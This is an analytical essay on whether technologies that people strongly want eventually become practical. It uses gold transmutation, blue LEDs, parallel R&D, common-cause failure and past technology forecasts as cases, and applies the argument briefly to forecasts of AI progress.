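# Technologies That Stayed Impractical Despite Strong Incentives, and What They Say About Workaround Arguments

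## What a workaround argument claims

Some technologies stay impractical for decades or even centuries, although people want them badly and somebody is paying for the work. When a critic points to an obstacle, a common reply is that people will find a way around it if they have enough money and talent. This reply is called a workaround argument. Some cases in the history of technology support it and others count against it. The oldest of these cases is the attempt to make gold.

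### Making gold

Chrysopoeia was the alchemists' word for turning a base metal such as lead into gold. *Alchemy by pure light* (Jowett, 2025) traces these attempts back at least to Zosimos of Panopolis, around 300 CE, and counts Isaac Newton among the later practitioners. The alchemists failed because lead and gold are separate elements, with 82 and 79 protons in the nucleus, and chemical reactions don't change the nucleus. They had no means of knowing this, and no amount of skill would have helped. Nuclear reactions can change the nucleus, and in 1940 physicists at Harvard made gold by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons from a cyclotron, a kind of particle accelerator.

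In 1980 a team at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California fired carbon and neon nuclei at bismuth foil and found gold among the fragments. According to Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?*, the accelerator cost about $5,000 an hour to run, and the team used it for about a day. Glenn Seaborg, the Nobel laureate who was the study's senior author, said that gold made this way would cost more than one quadrillion dollars an ounce. Gold then sold for about $560 an ounce, so by his estimate making it would cost nearly two trillion times the market price.

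The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does no better at making gold. Lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other there can lose protons to each other's electromagnetic fields, and a lead nucleus that loses three becomes gold. In May 2025, CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* put the yield of the four main experiments from 2015 to 2018 at about 86 billion gold nuclei, or 29 trillionths of a gram. Jowett explains that most of it consists of unstable isotopes (variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons), and that all of it smashes into the machine within a fraction of a second. The purified lead used costs more by weight than gold.

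These figures are a little unfair to gold-making, since nobody at Berkeley or CERN was trying to do it cheaply.

### Linch's question

In *What are examples of technologies which would be a big deal*, Linch (2021) asked readers of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, for technologies that met four conditions: the people working on the technology believed that doing it once would lead to doing it cheaply and at scale; somebody eventually did it; it never mattered much, because it did not scale; and in hindsight a cheap version would still have been a big deal. Linch suspected that many in the movement assume that whatever people can do once they can eventually do cheaply, and that they apply this assumption to human-level AI, anti-ageing treatments and cultured meat. Alchemy was the only counterexample Linch knew of.

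Some of the answers Linch got were lists: Nikola Tesla's tower for wireless electricity, thorium reactors, better keyboard layouts. The more useful ones examined the question itself. A commenter called kokotajlod suggested Moon landings, fusion and nuclear power, then partly withdrew them, saying that they could scale perfectly well and that politics or culture had stopped them. JP Addison replied that this seemed true only of nuclear power. Charlie Steiner wanted to separate things that are merely expensive from things that resist economies of scale. Private tutoring stays expensive because hiring more tutors does not make each one cheaper, and a large computer program may get harder to maintain as it grows. Other products depend on a scarce material, as the red phosphor in old television tubes depended on europium. Steiner thought the solution in such cases, if one existed, would probably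 be better technology that allowed a workaround.

Harrison D then asked how anyone can tell "can't scale up" from "can't scale up (yet)". Tungsten rods dropped from orbit as weapons are too expensive today because lifting them costs so much, but a working space elevator might change that. Linch accepted the point, and thought it would matter a good deal if technologies that were scientifically sound but uneconomic often became practical decades later through an entirely different approach.

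Gold is a hard case for the distinction between "cannot" and "not yet". David Morrissey, one of the Berkeley experimenters, told Scientific American that the energy and money spent "will always far exceed" the gold produced, which is a verdict of "cannot". *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, July 2025), from the company Marathon Fusion, amounts to a "not yet". Its method starts with the isotope mercury-198. A sufficiently fast neutron knocks another neutron out of the nucleus and leaves mercury-197, which decays into stable gold-197 with a half-life of 64 hours. The reaction needs neutrons above about 9 million electronvolts. Fission reactors supply very few of those, but the fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases neutrons at 14.1 million.

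The neutrons would add almost nothing to the plant's costs. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and the plant has to use its neutrons to breed replacement tritium from lithium. Some neutrons are always lost, so every design needs a material, usually lead, beryllium or lithium, that turns one neutron into two. Rutkowski and colleagues use mercury instead. In their simulations, the plant makes about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat. At $100,000 a kilogram, that gold would be worth about $200 million, compared with the roughly $175 million they expect the same plant to earn from electricity.

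The result is still only a simulation by a company with an interest in the answer. A plant would need a stock of 100 to 400 tonnes of mercury-198 per gigawatt, and that isotope makes up only a tenth of natural mercury. The gold would also be slightly radioactive. It would have to be stored for about 14 years before it could be shipped without a radioactive label, and for nearly 18 before an ounce was no more radioactive than a banana. Most importantly, nobody yet runs a fusion power plant. A follow-up paper, *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (Parisi and Azad, 2026), extends the calculation to the heavier mercury isotopes and values the world's extractable mercury at about $174 trillion. That estimate is hard to accept as stated, because it assumes the price of gold would stay fixed while several times as much gold as all the mines could still yield was added to the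 supply.

Parisi and Azad credit the first observation of the mercury-198 reaction to Sherr, Bainbridge and Anderson, the physicists behind the Harvard experiment. The reaction has therefore been known for over eighty years, and the new idea is a cheaper source of neutrons. The proposed workaround depends on that source, which is also an impractical technology.

### The argument and its three levels

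According to the workaround argument, when people want a technology strongly enough, they put money and talent into many paths towards it, so an obstacle on one path will not stop the technology because somebody will find another.

Whether that is true depends a lot on what "the technology" means, as opposed to the goal it serves or the route to building it. A goal is what people want, such as more gold. A technology is a device or process that would supply it, such as transmutation. A route is a way of building the technology, such as the alchemist's furnace, the particle accelerator or the fusion plant lined with mercury. Similarly, *The structure of invention*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (2007), describes the invention of radically new technologies as linking a purpose or need to an effect that can satisfy it. As a passage from Arthur's later book quoted in Issues in Science and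 Technology's *An -ology of technology* points out, the linking idea then raises problems that need their own solutions. Routes therefore contain smaller routes for solving these problems.

People did get more gold, but through better extraction rather than transmutation. In 1887 John MacArthur, a chemist working with two doctors in Glasgow, found that a cyanide solution would draw gold out of ore. Mines in New Zealand were using the process by 1889, and mines in South Africa by 1890. Habashi (1999), in *One Hundred Years of Cyanidation*, credits it with doubling world gold production within two decades. That may slightly overstate the effect of cyanide, since the 1939 Canadian yearbook, from Statistics Canada, lists South Africa's rise as a producer alongside the cyanide process. But according to the yearbook, cyanide also raised output in most gold-producing countries.

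Someone in 1700 might have reasoned that people want gold so badly that they are bound to find a way to get it. As a claim about the goal, this was correct. As a claim about transmutation, it has so far failed, apart from the production of a few picograms. As a claim about the furnace, it was hopeless from the start, and no amount of funding would have changed that. Because the three claims sound much the same, it is easy to cite success at the goal as evidence for a claim about the technology, which it does not support.

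### From possible to widespread

"Find a way" is also vague because a technology can succeed to different degrees. It is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and demonstrated once somebody has done it. It is practical when it works cheaply and reliably enough to compete with what people already use, and widespread when a large share of those who could use it do. Making gold from other elements has been demonstrated since 1940 but has never become practical.

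The ladder resolves a puzzle that kokotajlod raised in reply to Linch. Transmutation is cheaper now than when physicists first did it, and they could do far more of it if they chose, so in a sense it has scaled, yet nobody bothers. These facts are compatible because a process can get a thousand times cheaper and still be nowhere near practical.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses a finer version of the same ladder, with eleven steps from an initial idea, through prototypes and commercial operation, to predictable growth. Its commentary *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports how 640 energy technologies have moved along it. Of the almost 400 designs and components that were not yet on the market, around 40% have climbed at least one step since 2020. Of those already commercially available in 2020, only 20% have gone any further, and about 115 technologies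 are now on sale but hardly anyone deploys them. A technology can be on sale without being practical, and the IEA puts much of the blame on weak demand and on rules that favour older equipment. Still, the figures suggest that much of the difficulty can remain after a product exists.

Figures like these are base rates. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to be of use in forecasting it, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome in question occurred. Everything hangs on "similar enough". Denkenberger, another of those who answered Linch, cited an estimate that 2 to 10% of patents earn enough money to be worth keeping up. But most patents cover things that few people were ever desperate to have, and the IEA's 20% covers only about five years. Neither number can say how often a technology that the world badly wanted, and paid for, failed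 to arrive. (Nor can a handful of cases that happen to come to mind, which is how alchemy got into the discussion.)

A technology is good evidence about the workaround argument only if the incentive to develop it was strong. Here a strong incentive means a large expected reward, shown by sustained spending from governments or firms over at least two decades, since people can want a technology without investing in it. Nuclear gold-making does poorly on this test. The reward was always obvious, but the experiments were physics research that happened to yield gold. Gold-making is therefore weak evidence about the argument, even though it illustrates it well.

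### Six outcomes

Past cases end in more ways than success and failure, and six outcome codes cover them.

| Outcome code | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived as planned | The technology became practical by the route its backers were funding, even if late | Wind turbines |
| Arrived by another route | The early routes failed and a different one worked | Blue light-emitting diodes |
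| Goal met by another technology | People got what they wanted from something else | More gold, through cyanide |
| Works but does not pay | The technology does its job at too high a cost | Gold from particle accelerators |
| Not yet working | Nobody has made the technology do its job | Fusion power |
| Held back by choice | Governments or the public declined a technology that could have been practical | Nuclear fission, in some countries |

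Wind power, like solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, began development after the oil crisis of the 1970s, according to the IEA, and took decades to pay off. The supersonic airliner Concorde is a more familiar candidate than gold for "works but does not pay". Fusion is placed where it is because researchers have shown that it works as a physical process, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026), but whether it can work economically is still an open question. The fission example is the most contestable of the six. Parisi and Azad take its history as proof that environmental worries can be decisive, while someone who blames construction costs would move it up two rows.

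The blue light-emitting diode, or LED, is about the best example supporting the workaround argument. By the late 1960s manufacturers were selling red and green LEDs, and adding blue would have made white light possible. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources* (2014), early attempts with zinc selenide and silicon carbide gave no efficient light. Gallium nitride looked promising, but when researchers at Philips tried it in the late 1950s they could grow only a powder, and they switched to another material. A new growth method revived interest around 1970, but the crystals were still rough and impure, and nobody could turn gallium nitride into a good p-type semiconductor, one whose mobile charges are positive. An LED needs a p-type layer joined to a layer whose mobile charges are negative,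 and it gives off light where the two kinds of charge meet. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Physics recognizes research leading to high-brightness blue LEDs* notes that most groups had stopped exploring gallium nitride by 1980.

Isamu Akasaki, in Japan, had not. In 1986 Akasaki, Hiroshi Amano and their co-workers grew good crystals by first coating the sapphire base with a 30-nanometre film of aluminium nitride. A few years later they noticed that an electron beam improved the p-type material. Shuji Nakamura, at a small chemical company, worked out why. Hydrogen had been disabling the added magnesium, and heating the crystal was enough to reactivate the magnesium. Efficient blue LEDs followed in the 1990s, and the three shared the 2014 Nobel Prize.

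The technology arrived, but anyone who had backed zinc selenide had chosen the wrong material. Most of the field had given up on the material that succeeded, and a sensible observer in 1980 might well have listed it among the blocked routes. Whether this counts as another route or as the original Philips route, thirty years late, depends on how finely one divides routes. Gold, which appears in two rows of the table, is similarly ambiguous. A case needs a stated goal, technology and route before it can be coded.

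People now make workaround arguments in two disputes about AI. When someone predicts that a shortage, such as of training data or electricity, will stall progress, a common reply is that companies with so much money at stake will find another way to continue. When someone names something that even a very capable AI could not do, the reply is often that such a system would find a method its critics had not thought of.

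## The argument step by step, and where it can fail

People rarely spell out the workaround argument. They usually rely on a general principle about how technology develops, and a few writers have stated such principles carefully enough for others to check.

### General versions of the argument

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes the broadest version, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It states that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A capability here is closer to a goal than to a technology, because Bostrom leaves open which technology will supply it.

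Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might depend on a technology that physics and the available materials allow, but that is too difficult to develop even with endless effort. Or people might be able to develop the technology but never do so, even though other research continues. Apart from such cases, Bostrom expects even neglected capabilities to arrive, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding eventually make the direct route easy. A footnote compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring. The summary in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out the words "important" and "basic", which makes the claim much stronger. It then implies that people would someday obtain every capability that physics allows,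 including those nobody has a use for.

Writing for The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom made a similar point about machine superintelligence, meaning machines that far exceed human intelligence. Several paths "should get there eventually", though nobody knows which will get there first. Programmers might borrow principles from the brain without copying its biology, derive intelligence mathematically, or rely on sheer computing power. They might also scan a human brain slice by slice and run the copy on a computer. Or people might first improve their own intelligence, which would speed up computer science. (Large language models, which have gone furthest since then, fit loosely under the brain-inspired path and owe a good deal to computing power.)

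In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) tries to restate physics as an account of which transformations something could bring about and which nothing could. On this account, a transformation is possible if the laws of nature set no limit short of perfection on how accurately and repeatedly something could perform it. Suppose that no law forbids a transformation, but that some obstacle would block it whatever anyone came to know. If it were true that the obstacle must always remain, that truth would itself be a law of nature, which contradicts the supposition. The only obstacles left are a lack of knowledge or wealth, which Deutsch calls "parochial". In Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch sees "no insuperable impediments to the creation of knowledge" apart from the laws of physics.

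This can look like a tautology, as if it said only that people can solve a problem if they know how. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises that objection and replies that the claim has substance because it denies that there are barriers to knowledge. That means ignorance is always curable, which could be false. But the claim is still about what people could do, and Deutsch explicitly allows that people may never perform a transformation that is possible.

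The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a bolder claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that each method of solving a problem gives exponential growth until its potential is exhausted, and then a fundamentally different method takes over. His main example is computing, which passed from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes how engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and then transistors replaced the tubes. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected the shrinking of transistors to run its course by 2019, but he did not expect the growth of computing to end then. Kurzweil extends the pattern to technology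 in general, but computing is an unusually favourable example, because a next method was always ready in time.

The economist Julian Simon wrote about copper, farmland and energy. In *Resources and Population*, Simon (1996) describes a sequence in which growing demand makes a resource scarce, scarcity raises its price, and the higher price prompts people to look for new supplies and substitutes. "Most seekers fail, but eventually some succeed", and the discoveries leave people better off than if the shortage had never occurred. The chapter *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations* adds that what matters is the services people get from copper, which other materials may supply. Simon also cautions there that not all problems are soluble "in the forms in which they are presented".

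### The premises

A workaround argument strong enough to support a forecast needs six premises:

1. Physics permits the goal.
2. There are many routes to it.
3. The routes do not all fail for the same reason.
4. Incentives keep the search going.
5. Some route ends up costing less than it is worth.
6. This happens within the time that matters.

If the forecast is about a particular technology, "goal" in the first premise has to mean that technology. The premises also have to hold together. Someone who gives each a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, can give all six only a 53% chance. (The technology might still arrive if one of them is false. For example, a single route may be enough.)

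People often don't know whether physics permits what they want, which is a problem for the first premise. Alchemists, for instance, knew of no law against making gold in a furnace. Deutsch says that disputes over whether controlled fusion, immortality and molecular assemblers (machines that would build things molecule by molecule) are possible have rested more on the participants' intuitions than on science. Known laws can show that a device is impossible, but Deutsch argues that in the usual way of doing physics, they can't show that it is possible until somebody has designed one.

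The best reply is to point to an example in nature. The human brain shows that a physical system can be generally intelligent, and the Sun shows that fusion can release energy. Both are strong evidence, but the brain is stronger because it already does what AI researchers want a machine to do, whereas the Sun is not a power plant and nobody could build one like it. Where nature offers no example, Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and established physics to study systems that nobody can build yet. Bostrom concedes that considerable work of this kind on molecular nanotechnology had not produced a consensus about whether it is feasible.

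Routes are easy to overcount. Bostrom's discussion of computing power includes AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would be superintelligent with enough computing power, but he adds that the amount required is physically impossible. So AIXI isn't a route in any useful sense. Agar's (2016) reply to Bostrom, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, separates unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they can't. A count of routes should probably make the same distinction.

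Simon's defenders would answer that counting known routes misses the ones nobody has thought of. McDonagh, in *A Reply to Herman Daly's criticism of Julian Simon's The Ultimate Resource*, explains Simon's view that people can never really know they are running out of a resource, because they cannot know what future discoveries will let them use. Blue LEDs support this, since in 1980 nobody could have listed "heat the crystal to drive out the hydrogen" as a route. But the same ignorance also counts against optimists, because they cannot know that another route exists.

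### Many routes and one barrier

Having many routes helps because only one of them has to work. Suppose there are N routes, each with a chance p of success, and that they succeed or fail independently. Each fails with chance 1 − p, so all of them fail with chance (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that at least one route works rises quickly with the number of routes. If each route has only a 10% chance of working, the overall chance is 88% with twenty routes and 99% with fifty. The workaround argument gets much of its appeal from this calculation, even if the person making the argument hasn't worked it out.

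The economist Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, recommends funding several approaches at once when the advance sought is large, when it is very uncertain which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through an example from Nelson's 1961 article, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of showing that its design is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while any other needs another $100 million and 50 months. The expected total is $90 million and 58 months with one prototype, and $88 million and 50.8 months with two. The second prototype saves more than it costs because it reduces the chance that the air force will have to develop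 a bad design.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes in turn, and stopping at the first good one, lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months, so there is a trade-off between time and money after all. More importantly for the workaround argument, the example also leaves out the possibility that every design fails. Even a bad design eventually becomes a working aeroplane, so the air force is uncertain only about the cost and the date.

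The atomic bomb fits the argument better. According to Scherer, the United States initially supported five methods of producing the material for it, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The centrifuge had been among the most promising in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the government cancelled its plant in November 1942. Anyone who had backed only the centrifuge would have got nothing from it during the war, although poorer countries later preferred it. But the product of all five methods was useful only if it could sustain a chain reaction, which nobody had yet demonstrated in May 1942. If splitting nuclei had released too few neutrons, all five would have failed as routes to a bomb.

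An obstacle like that is a shared barrier, one that lies across all the routes. Let c be the chance that such a barrier exists, and let p now be each route's chance if it doesn't. The chance of success becomes

(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The term in square brackets is at most 1, so the whole expression is at most 1 − c, however many routes there are. The results below use p = 10% and c = 30%.

| Number of routes | Chance of success with no shared barrier | Chance of success with a 30% risk of one |
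|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |
| 50 | 99% | 70% |

Going from twenty routes to fifty adds nine percentage points in the right-hand column, and further routes would add less than one more point, however many were added. Halving the risk of a shared barrier, from 30% to 15%, would help more, raising the chance with twenty routes from 61% to 75%. Finding out whether a barrier exists can therefore be worth more than funding another thirty routes.

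Even a forecaster who judges each route correctly can easily make this mistake. In this example, each route has a 7% chance of working once the barrier is taken into account. If the forecaster treats the routes as independent, they will calculate a 97% chance that at least one of fifty works, when the right answer is 70%.

Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. A nuclear plant has backup pumps and generators so that one failure won't disable a safety system, but a single cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error, can disable several at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. The simplest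 way to model them is the beta-factor model, which assumes that the common cause makes every component in the group fail, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. The shared-barrier formula likewise assumes that a shared barrier blocks every route.

Suppose a pump fails once in every 100 times operators need it. Two independent pumps would both fail once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, they will both fail about eleven times in 10,000. A third pump would hardly help, because the shared cause alone accounts for ten of the eleven. Another NRC report groups components by similarities in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. One could compare routes in a similar way, for instance by asking whether they need the same material or depend on the same unproven piece of physics.

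Competition can make this worse. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) criticise earlier models for assuming that the risks of research projects are independent, and show that rivals in a winner-takes-all race tend to choose projects that are too similar. In their model, a firm's costs rise as it moves away from the middle of the range of projects. A firm that does so bears all the extra cost but gets only part of the benefit, because its rival also becomes more likely to win alone. Fifty companies competing for the same prize may therefore amount to far fewer than fifty independent attempts.

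Defenders of the workaround argument have two good replies. The first is that a barrier often blocks only some of the routes. Suppose the twenty routes fall into four families of five, and each family has its own separate 30% risk of a barrier. The chance of success is then 74%, compared with 61% if a single 30% risk covers all twenty routes and 88% if there is no such risk. With more families, the chance would approach certainty. Blue LEDs roughly fit this pattern, since zinc selenide and gallium nitride had different problems. The second reply is that failures sometimes help. Dasgupta and Maskin note that in basic research there may be only one right way to solve a problem, and nobody knows in advance which it is. Each wrong way that researchers eliminate then makes the remaining ones more promising.

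A workaround argument is a fair reply to a critic who has found a flaw in one design, but not to one who has found a law that rules out every design. Deutsch gives the example of a perpetual motion machine. One can explain its failure by saying that a certain axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, or that the machine would violate a conservation law. Both explanations are true, but an inventor who understood only the first might waste years trying to build better axles.

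### Money, cost and time

Somebody has to keep paying for the search. Simon argues that prices ensure this, since the reward for a solution rises as the shortage gets worse. But a high price rewards any solution, including a substitute. If manufacturers replace steel with aluminium, the steel shortage eases and the incentive to find a cheaper way to make steel weakens, so that search loses its sponsors even though manufacturers have the material they need.

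Sponsors also give up, as most groups working on gallium nitride had by 1980. Bostrom replies that the conjecture doesn't depend on anyone staying interested in a particular technology. As long as science as a whole advances, a neglected route may become so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". This is plausible, but the argument then relies on a long wait rather than a strong incentive.

The premise about cost is probably the one that people skip most often. Simon's answer to biologists who mocked the idea of making copper from other elements as "alchemy" was that there is "no physical impossibility, only a cost factor". The word "only" is doing a lot of work there, given that the cost factor for gold at Berkeley was nearly two trillion. (Simon did add that the falling cost of raw materials made transmutation unnecessary for the foreseeable future, which is another way of saying that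 it would not pay.)

The optimist can say that cost is largely a matter of knowledge. Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations that someone could perform without creating new knowledge, and uses gold to show how a question about what is physically possible can include a cost. Relativity forbids turning a mass m of hydrogen into a larger mass M of gold with less energy than (M − m)c², where c is here the speed of light. If the hydrogen has at least as much mass as the gold, this sets no minimum energy. The enormous cost of making gold in accelerators therefore comes from the machines and their inefficiency, and better machines could in principle reduce it. Simon similarly argues that research on one problem may bring diminishing returns, but new kinds of technology change the problem, so the old diminishing returns no longer apply.

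Neither point shows that the cost will fall far enough. A large gap between the physical minimum and the actual cost leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't mean anyone will know how to close the gap. The technology also has to beat its competitors, which may be getting cheaper too.

Even if all this works out, it may take too long, and neither Bostrom nor Deutsch claims otherwise. Bostrom's conjecture is about what people will "eventually" obtain, and only if technological development continues. He says he has no strong opinion about when machine intelligence will arrive, and that it could come much sooner or very much later than 2050, the date by which leading researchers in a survey had given it a 50% chance. The newsletter The Wolf Report points out that Deutsch's principle sets no date either. The principle would still be true if people took a million years to solve a problem, or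 died out first.

Simon promises solutions only in the long run, and he illustrates the difficulty with a joke about a man whose girlfriend has just left him. When friends tell him he will get over it in time, he asks, "What am I going to do tonight?" Simon answers that population grows slowly enough for industry to adjust. That may be right about copper, but it is less reassuring to a patient who needs a drug this year, or to investors whose money will run out in five years.

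Kurzweil does give dates, which makes those claims riskier and easier to test. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the expected date of the singularity, a sudden and extreme acceleration of technological change, had been receding by about a year every year. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected it before 2000. In 1993 Vernor Vinge expected it before 2023, and in 2005 Kurzweil expected it by 2045. The last of these dates is still to come, and a missed date doesn't show that the singularity will never happen. But someone who is right that it will happen can still give very bad advice about when to prepare for it.

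For some purposes, "eventually" is good enough. Bostrom was writing about the long-term future of humanity, where a delay of a century may not matter much. When a delay does matter, money can shorten it, but only up to a point. In Nelson's fighter example, a second prototype cuts the expected time from 58 months to about 51. A hundred prototypes would cut it to 40 months, the minimum, because building a prototype takes 20 months and finishing even a good design takes another 20.

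## Choosing cases fairly, and how often forecast technologies arrived

Linch asked the EA Forum for technologies that somebody had made work once but that never came to matter. The answers can't show how common such disappointments are, because only disappointments qualified. Suppose people have badly wanted a thousand technologies. A list of twenty famous failures might look the same whether 900 of the thousand arrived or only 100.

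Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases by the result one wants to measure. A list of famous successes has the opposite bias. The blue LED is well known because it worked, and Kurzweil's chart of computing speeds contains only machines that somebody managed to build. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the large American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the same habit in arguments about forecasting. People list a few forecasts that look prescient to argue that long-range forecasting is feasible, or a few that failed badly to argue that it isn't.

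A fair way to choose cases is to take lists of forecast technologies written before anyone knew which would arrive, and count how many did. Researchers have scored several such lists, and their results differ a lot, partly because they counted in different ways.

### What changes the count

Whether a forecast counts as realised can depend on whether we count the technology in general or a particular route to it. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, gives an example from Japan's national surveys of technology experts. In 1971 the experts forecast solar cell materials that would convert more than 20% of the light they receive, and later assessors counted that as realised. In 1987 the experts forecast large cells with the same efficiency made from amorphous silicon, which has no regular crystal structure. They expected these by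 1998, and later by 2004, but assessors still counted them as unrealised at the end of 2009. The next survey kept the efficiency target but left out the material.

The arrival rate also depends on when counting starts. In a hypothetical set of 100 technologies, 50 arrive in the first twenty years of effort, 20 arrive in the next twenty, and 30 never arrive. Counted from the beginning, 70% arrive within forty years. But people tend to call a technology "long pursued" only after it has failed for a couple of decades. A list made at that point leaves out the 50 early successes, and only 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, arrive in the next twenty years. The 70% figure applies to a new project, and the 40% figure applies to one that has already failed for twenty years.

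Then there are censored cases, which are still open when the count is made. Suppose four technologies in a list of ten have arrived, people have abandoned three, and three are still in development. Counting the open cases as failures gives 40%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. Leaving them out gives 57%, but that assumes they will end like the closed ones, and slow cases may well not. (How much a long run of failure should lower one's expectations is a separate statistical question.)

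These problems suggest some rules for a fair count:

1. Cases come from a list, or a rule, that somebody fixed before knowing the outcomes.
2. The person counting writes down the goal, the technology and the route first, and then judges the technology.
3. Governments or firms spent money on the technology for at least two decades. The clock starts when the spending does, and spending after the technology arrives counts, so that quick successes stay in.
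4. A technology has arrived only when it is practical.
5. The count has a closing date, and cases still open on that date appear separately.
6. Technologies that people chose not to use also appear separately.

No published list satisfies all six rules. Choosing fusion power or supersonic airliners because they are famous for their difficulties breaks the first rule. These cases can still illustrate how barriers work, but they don't show how often barriers keep a technology impractical.

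### Technologies that people turned down

The last rule exists because some technologies stay unused for reasons that have little to do with engineering. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, calls these cases "resisted technological temptations." Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* defines them as cases where concerns such as ethics, or risks to distant people, outweighed the incentive to go ahead. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases that AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated.

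One is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have largely prevented the experiments needed before it could be used. Even writing about it was close to taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the silence in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

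Nuclear power is another case. Italy banned it, and AI Impacts holds that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first one for a covid vaccine happened only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods. AI Impacts attributes this partly to lopsided incentives. Regulators get blamed for approving something that goes badly, but they get little credit if it goes well and no blame for rejecting something good.

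None of the three is a clear example of a practical technology that people declined. Nobody knows how well geoengineering would work, because so few people have been able to test it. Nuclear power is hard to classify because refusing a technology for long enough can make it uneconomic. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

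AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason for doubt is the size of the incentive. Much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever did the work, and the real incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Geoengineering would probably not meet the spending rule.

A workable test is to ask what would have happened if nobody had objected. If the technology would have done its job at a competitive cost, it belongs under "held back by choice". If it would have failed or cost too much anyway, it belongs under one of the other codes, and if nobody can tell, the case is open. The distinction matters because a refusal isn't evidence that engineers get stuck. A refusal still counts against a forecast that a technology will come into use, since objections can prevent that just as physical limits can.

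AI Impacts has not investigated one of its candidates, the use of nuclear explosions in construction. That idea is also one of the worst misses in the best-known list of technology forecasts.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities judged every item.

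In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports how judges scored each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 meaning "Okay" and 3 meaning "Not Yet". About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts received at home. The worst were human hibernation, cheap ground-based missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining.

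The rule is fairly strict. If five judges say "Okay" and three say "Not Yet", the average is about 2.4 and the forecast fails, although most of the judges think the technology arrived. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were also so vague that the judges could hardly agree. So the true share may be somewhat above 45%, but it is unlikely to be close to what the forecasters expected. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these innovations would arrive by 2000. They might have meant something weaker by this, but they followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they rated as even bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser points out that this allows odds as high as five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred likelier still.

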